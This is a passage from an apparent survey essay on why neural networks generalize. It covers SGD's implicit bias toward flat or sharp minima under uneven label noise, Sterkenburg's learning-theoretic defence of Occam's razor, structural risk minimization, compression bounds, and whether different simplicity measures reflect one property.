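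The random batches of SGD may add a bias toward flat minima. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a strong bias of this kind, using a version of sharpness that adjusts for the geometry of the model's predictions. If two minima have the same loss and one is twice as sharp, SGD favours the flatter one by a factor of about 2^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. This formula assumes all the adjusted eigenvalues at a minimum are equal, which is unrealistic, but the paper derives the bias itself without that assumption.

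*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for deep linear networks with noisy labels. In their model, SGD tends toward solutions at which the gradient varies least from one batch to another. This variation weights each output's sensitivity by the noise in that output's labels, whereas sharpness adds up the sensitivities without weights.

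Suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.01 for the first output and 1 for the second. A solution with squared sensitivities of 1 and 1 has a sharpness of 2 and a gradient variance of 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Another solution, with squared sensitivities of 4 and 0.5, has a sharpness of 4.5 but a gradient variance of 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54. SGD would favour this solution, though it is more than twice as sharp.

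Xu and colleagues proved that SGD selects the flattest solution in their model only if the label noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise the solution it selects can be arbitrarily sharp. For a simple two-output task, their formula implies that a very deep network ends up about three times as sharp as necessary if one output has 100 times the noise variance of the other, and about 25 times as sharp as necessary if the ratio is 10,000. They suggest this could contribute to sharpening in language models, since some words are much more predictable than others.

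Switching a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the sharpening, which ties the effect to SGD's random batches. More uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The theory applies to small learning rates and doesn't cover the edge of stability, so a large learning rate might suppress the effect.

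## Philosophical arguments over whether simplicity is one property

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers often cite it to explain why small norms, smooth functions or short descriptions should help a network generalize. A theorem supports the advice when "simple" describes the capacity of a whole class of models, but it is disputed whether anything comparable supports it when the word describes a single trained network.

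### A theorem about classes

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, bases a justification of the razor on the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. Suppose someone fixes a class of yes-or-no classifiers in advance and picks the member with the fewest training errors. If the class has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples every member's training error is probably close to its true error, and the chosen member is probably close to the best in the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples guarantees this. Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed is

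(VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where ε is the allowed difference between the two errors and δ is the chance of failure.

The first premise of the argument from this theorem is that one must keep the class simple to have the guarantee, and the second is that one should want the guarantee. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because it justifies simplicity only as a means to reliable learning.

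The guarantee holds even if the world isn't simple. It applies to any distribution of examples, as long as the training and test examples are drawn independently from that distribution. Suppose the true boundary between two categories is a circle, but someone considers only straight lines, and the best line is wrong on 30% of points. With enough examples, the line they choose will also be wrong on about 30% of the training points, so they can see that straight lines were a bad choice.

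Sterkenburg claims only that a simpler class of models comes with a better guarantee of finding the best model in that class. This is weaker than the usual form of Occam's razor, which holds that the simpler of two models with the same training error is likelier to be accurate. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that for every domain where the usual form is true, there is another where the reverse is true, and Sterkenburg agrees. Prior knowledge has to limit how far one follows the advice to prefer simpler classes, since the simplest possible class has one member and leaves nothing to learn.

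The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether the models in the class are simple. Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that the simplicity of individual models was "only incidental" to such results, because they depend only on the number of ways the class can label the data. Sterkenburg cites Herrmann's later "Anti-Occam algorithm", which uses small classes of models with long descriptions and has a parallel guarantee.

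### Trading fit for simplicity

Many problems call for a class too rich to have a finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a sequel with the same main title, extends the argument to these cases. One divides the rich class into a sequence of simpler ones, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. One then minimizes the training error plus a penalty proportional to

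√((VC dimension + ln(1/weight) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of examples. This method, structural risk minimization, accepts a worse fit in return for a simpler class. Sterkenburg proves that picking the lowest training error cannot give the corresponding guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension. It remains open whether some method without a penalty could, and Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation, which tests candidates on held-out parts of the training data, as a possible example.

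Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, had already argued that such a penalty can slow learning. They compare a simple and a complex family of models, neither of which contains the other. The data come from a model in one of the families, with noise added. They derive how many examples are enough to select a model from the right family, with and without the penalty.

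Suppose the families have VC dimensions of 10 and 100, the loss runs from 0 to 1, and the best model in the right family has an expected loss 0.2 lower than the best in the other. For 95% confidence, their formulas give roughly these numbers of examples:

| Source of the data | Lowest training error | Training error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple family | 36,000 | 9,000 |
| Complex family | 36,000 | 85,000 |

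A penalty on complexity helps if the world is simple and seems to hurt if it is complex. This suggests that only an assumption about the world can justify a preference for simplicity. The philosopher John Norton holds a general version of this view, in which appeals to simplicity are only shorthand for facts about the domain.

Sterkenburg replies in part that these numbers are upper limits, and a higher upper limit doesn't show that the method learns more slowly. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues themselves describe the numbers as sufficient but not necessary.

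A further reply is that the penalty can help a lot and does little harm when it doesn't help. With a hundred nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, equal weights and 95% confidence, the penalty makes the guaranteed distance from the best model 44% smaller than picking the lowest training error in the largest class does, if the best model is in class 25. If the best model is only in class 100, the distance is 2% larger. Sterkenburg calls this reasoning "luckiness", because one gains a lot if the ordering of the classes is lucky and loses little if it is not.

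The 2% loss is compatible with the table, where the penalty more than doubles the number of examples in the complex world, because the two calculations have different goals. Sterkenburg requires a low error, while Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues require a model from the right family. Even in their example, the penalty doesn't worsen the worst-case guarantee on the error.

Sterkenburg's last reply is that the user can detect a bad ordering from the results. If the method picks a model from an early class, the training error reliably indicates the true error, so a bad model will have a high training error. If the method picks from a late class despite the penalty, that also suggests a poor ordering. The user can then start again, though reusing the same data would weaken the guarantee, which requires choosing the classes in advance.

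These replies show that giving up some fit for simplicity can be sensible even when one doesn't know whether the world is simple. They don't cover networks trained until they fit every example, because those networks give up no fit.

### From classes to single models

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that newer explanations of generalization keep the name "Occam's razor" but apply it to something else. The older theory doesn't explain networks that fit their training data perfectly. The random-label experiment shows that the class of functions that training can reach is not simple, and these networks often generalize without trading fit for simplicity.

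Label noise creates a further problem. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, even the best possible model is wrong on 10% of new examples. A network with no training errors then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it is trained on. This rules out any guarantee that the gap shrinks to zero. But a guarantee that the error is at most 12% would still be informative, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that bounds on the gap become vacuous.

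The newer explanations start from the fact that many models fit the data perfectly, so the training method determines which one results. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero provably converges to the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Researchers then describe the property the method favors as a kind of simplicity. Mikhail Belkin, for instance, proposed in 2021 selecting the smoothest function that fits the data, and called this "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

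The explanation also requires that simpler perfect fits be more accurate on new data. If they are, it can account for the puzzling fact that enlarging a network often improves it even after it fits all its training data. The larger network can represent every function the smaller one can, so its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these accounts don't justify that last requirement. In the classical theory, a theorem connects capacity with generalization, so it is reasonable to call low capacity "simplicity". In the newer accounts, researchers call a property such as a low norm "simplicity" and rely on the word's favorable associations instead of a theorem. In the two-weight model, for example, calling the smallest-norm solution simple doesn't make it more likely to match the true rule.

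The critics consider two kinds of existing theorem that might fill the gap. Bounds based on norms and margins, they argue, still apply to classes, because they use the trained network's norm to pick out a class and then bound every member. Compression bounds apply to individual models, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which the critics regard as the assumption that needs defending.

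### The case for a single preference

The opposing view is that neural networks prefer simple functions, that real data mostly follow simple rules, and that this match explains why networks generalize. Andrew Gordon Wilson defended a version of it in 2025 using soft inductive bias, which allows a very wide range of models but prefers some of them, instead of excluding complex ones. For example, one might allow polynomials of any degree but choose a low degree when it fits equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Wilson thinks a flexible class, a requirement to fit the data and a preference for simplicity are enough to produce models that fit the data perfectly and still generalize.

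The evidence includes an earlier experiment in which Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a kernel method whose prior explicitly favours smooth functions. The behaviour is therefore not peculiar to neural networks.

Building on work by Goldblum and colleagues, Wilson identifies the simplicity bias of neural networks as a bias toward functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a Bayesian analysis and described networks as having an inbuilt Occam's razor.

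A preference for simple functions has to be strong because there can be far more complex ones. Up to 2^K functions have descriptions of K bits, so there can be about a thousand times as many 20-bit functions as 10-bit ones. If training were equally likely to find any function that fits the data, it would almost always find a complex one. A preference that halves a function's probability for each extra bit cancels this growth and gives simple functions a real chance of being found.

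Kolmogorov complexity also provides the best argument that the various measures track one property. The length of any working code is an upper bound on it, up to a constant that depends on the code. Small norms and flat minima can both give short codes, so one can treat them as rough estimates of the same quantity.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether code length predicts what a network learns. They assumed that a network behaves as if it minimizes the total length of a two-part code, one part describing the model and the other describing the data given the model. The network should therefore use a complex feature only when there are enough examples for the feature to shorten the data's description by more than it lengthens the model's.

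In the experiments, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour correlated with the answer and a small watermark, which could help only a network that had memorized many patterns. To estimate each feature's complexity, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only that feature was informative and added up the extra loss incurred while learning it. They then trained networks on images with competing features and recorded the number of examples at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to relying on another.

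The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, which is good evidence that one quantity governs the choice between features in these tasks. The test is partly circular, since it uses how fast networks learn each feature to predict what they learn. But it is not trivial, because the speeds were measured on features learned separately and the predictions concerned features in competition. Real networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

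"Simple" here means easy for a particular learner. Marty and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm's prior knowledge can change a model's description length, and that pretraining can shorten the description of a complex rule. They did not compare code length with the networks' norms, sharpness or learning coefficients, so the result doesn't show that those measures track the same preference.

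The preference did not always help, either. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, which fails when the link between colour and label changes. With more data, they switched to the digit's shape. In the watermark task, networks used the shape at first but switched to the watermarks as data increased, and watermarks are also unreliable in new conditions. Marty and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias by itself neither promotes nor prevents generalization. Both failures involve test images that differ systematically from the training images, a situation that ordinary generalization bounds don't cover.

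### What a code fixed in advance settles

The code-length bound limits the generalization gap of every model at once, each according to its own code length, and it holds for any distribution of examples. Read literally, then, Sterkenburg and colleagues are wrong when they write that they know of no theorem connecting any notion of an individual model's complexity with generalization. Sterkenburg even treats the bound as a special case of structural risk minimization in which each class contains one model, so the defence of structural risk minimization also applies to the bound. A lucky choice of code brings a large gain, and an unlucky one can be recognized by the long description or poor fit it produces.

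The complaint that compression bounds are tight only for suitable data also applies to the classical theorem. A small class guarantees a small generalization gap in any domain, but it gives a low error only if it contains a good model. Likewise, a short description guarantees a small gap in any domain, but the error is low only if some model with a short description fits the data.

The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the bound doesn't depend on short descriptions being simple in any ordinary sense. A different code can reverse which of two models has the shorter description, and the bound is valid under either code if one chooses it before seeing the data. The bound's penalty is therefore smallest for whichever models one favoured in advance. Sterkenburg quotes a standard textbook in which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David concede that "there is no inherent generalizability difference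 between hypotheses".

The assumption in the code can still be tested. Suppose a model described in 1,000 bits correctly labels all 10,000 examples in a yes-or-no task. At most 2^1,000 models have descriptions that short, but there are 2^10,000 ways to label the examples, so models of this length can fit at most one labeling in 2^9,000. If the code was fixed in advance, such a fit is overwhelming evidence that the labels have structure the code can express, even without assuming so beforehand.

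Fixing a code in advance thus answers the critics' objection about justification but not the one about explanation. It gives a reason to trust a particular compressed model without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound doesn't explain why real data should suit the codes that give trained networks short descriptions. The answer to that depends on the data.

### Why real data might suit the preference

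Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible answers without endorsing any. The broadest is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They add that one can't infer it from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success.

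Another answer is that people make data simple by deciding what to record and how to classify it. Networks would then find patterns that these choices helped create. This seems less plausible for internet text, which developers collect with little preparation.

A more modest answer is that particular kinds of data suit particular preferences. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs share statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels and power-law scaling, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

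This answer is the easiest to test, but it gives up a general Occam's razor. If images and tabular data require different preferences, a measure may predict generalization on one and fail on the other, and calling both preferences "simplicity" doesn't explain either result. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the move to local assumptions as something of a retreat.

### One role and several quantities

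Norms, flatness and description length can all play the same role in a theory of generalization without being the same property. Each can break ties among perfect fits, and each can supply a code or a prior for a bound. Similarly, a smoke detector and a heat sensor can both set off a fire alarm, but they detect different things, and a smouldering cable may trigger only one of them.

The argument from Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness, because two measures can both be upper bounds on one quantity without being good estimates of it. Suppose a code based on norms describes model X in 1,000 bits and model Y in 5,000, while a code based on rounding the weights takes 5,000 bits for X and 1,000 for Y. Apart from a constant for each code, all four numbers are upper bounds on the models' Kolmogorov complexity, yet the two codes rank the models in opposite orders.

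Generalization bounds can hold even when the measures of simplicity behind them disagree. Identifying one of several codes fixed in advance takes only a few extra bits, so each model can have a description nearly as short as the shortest that any of the codes allows. The success of bounds based on different measures is therefore no evidence that the measures are equivalent.

A learner can also have one preference that depends on several properties. In the linear model with Gaussian weights and noise, the code length of the labels includes both the squared norm of the fit and the log-determinant of the kernel matrix, and enlarging the kernel can lower one while raising the other. A learner that minimized the code length would have a single preference, for short codes. The experiment by Marty and colleagues supports a single preference in this sense, but it doesn't show that the quantities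 contributing to it are the same.
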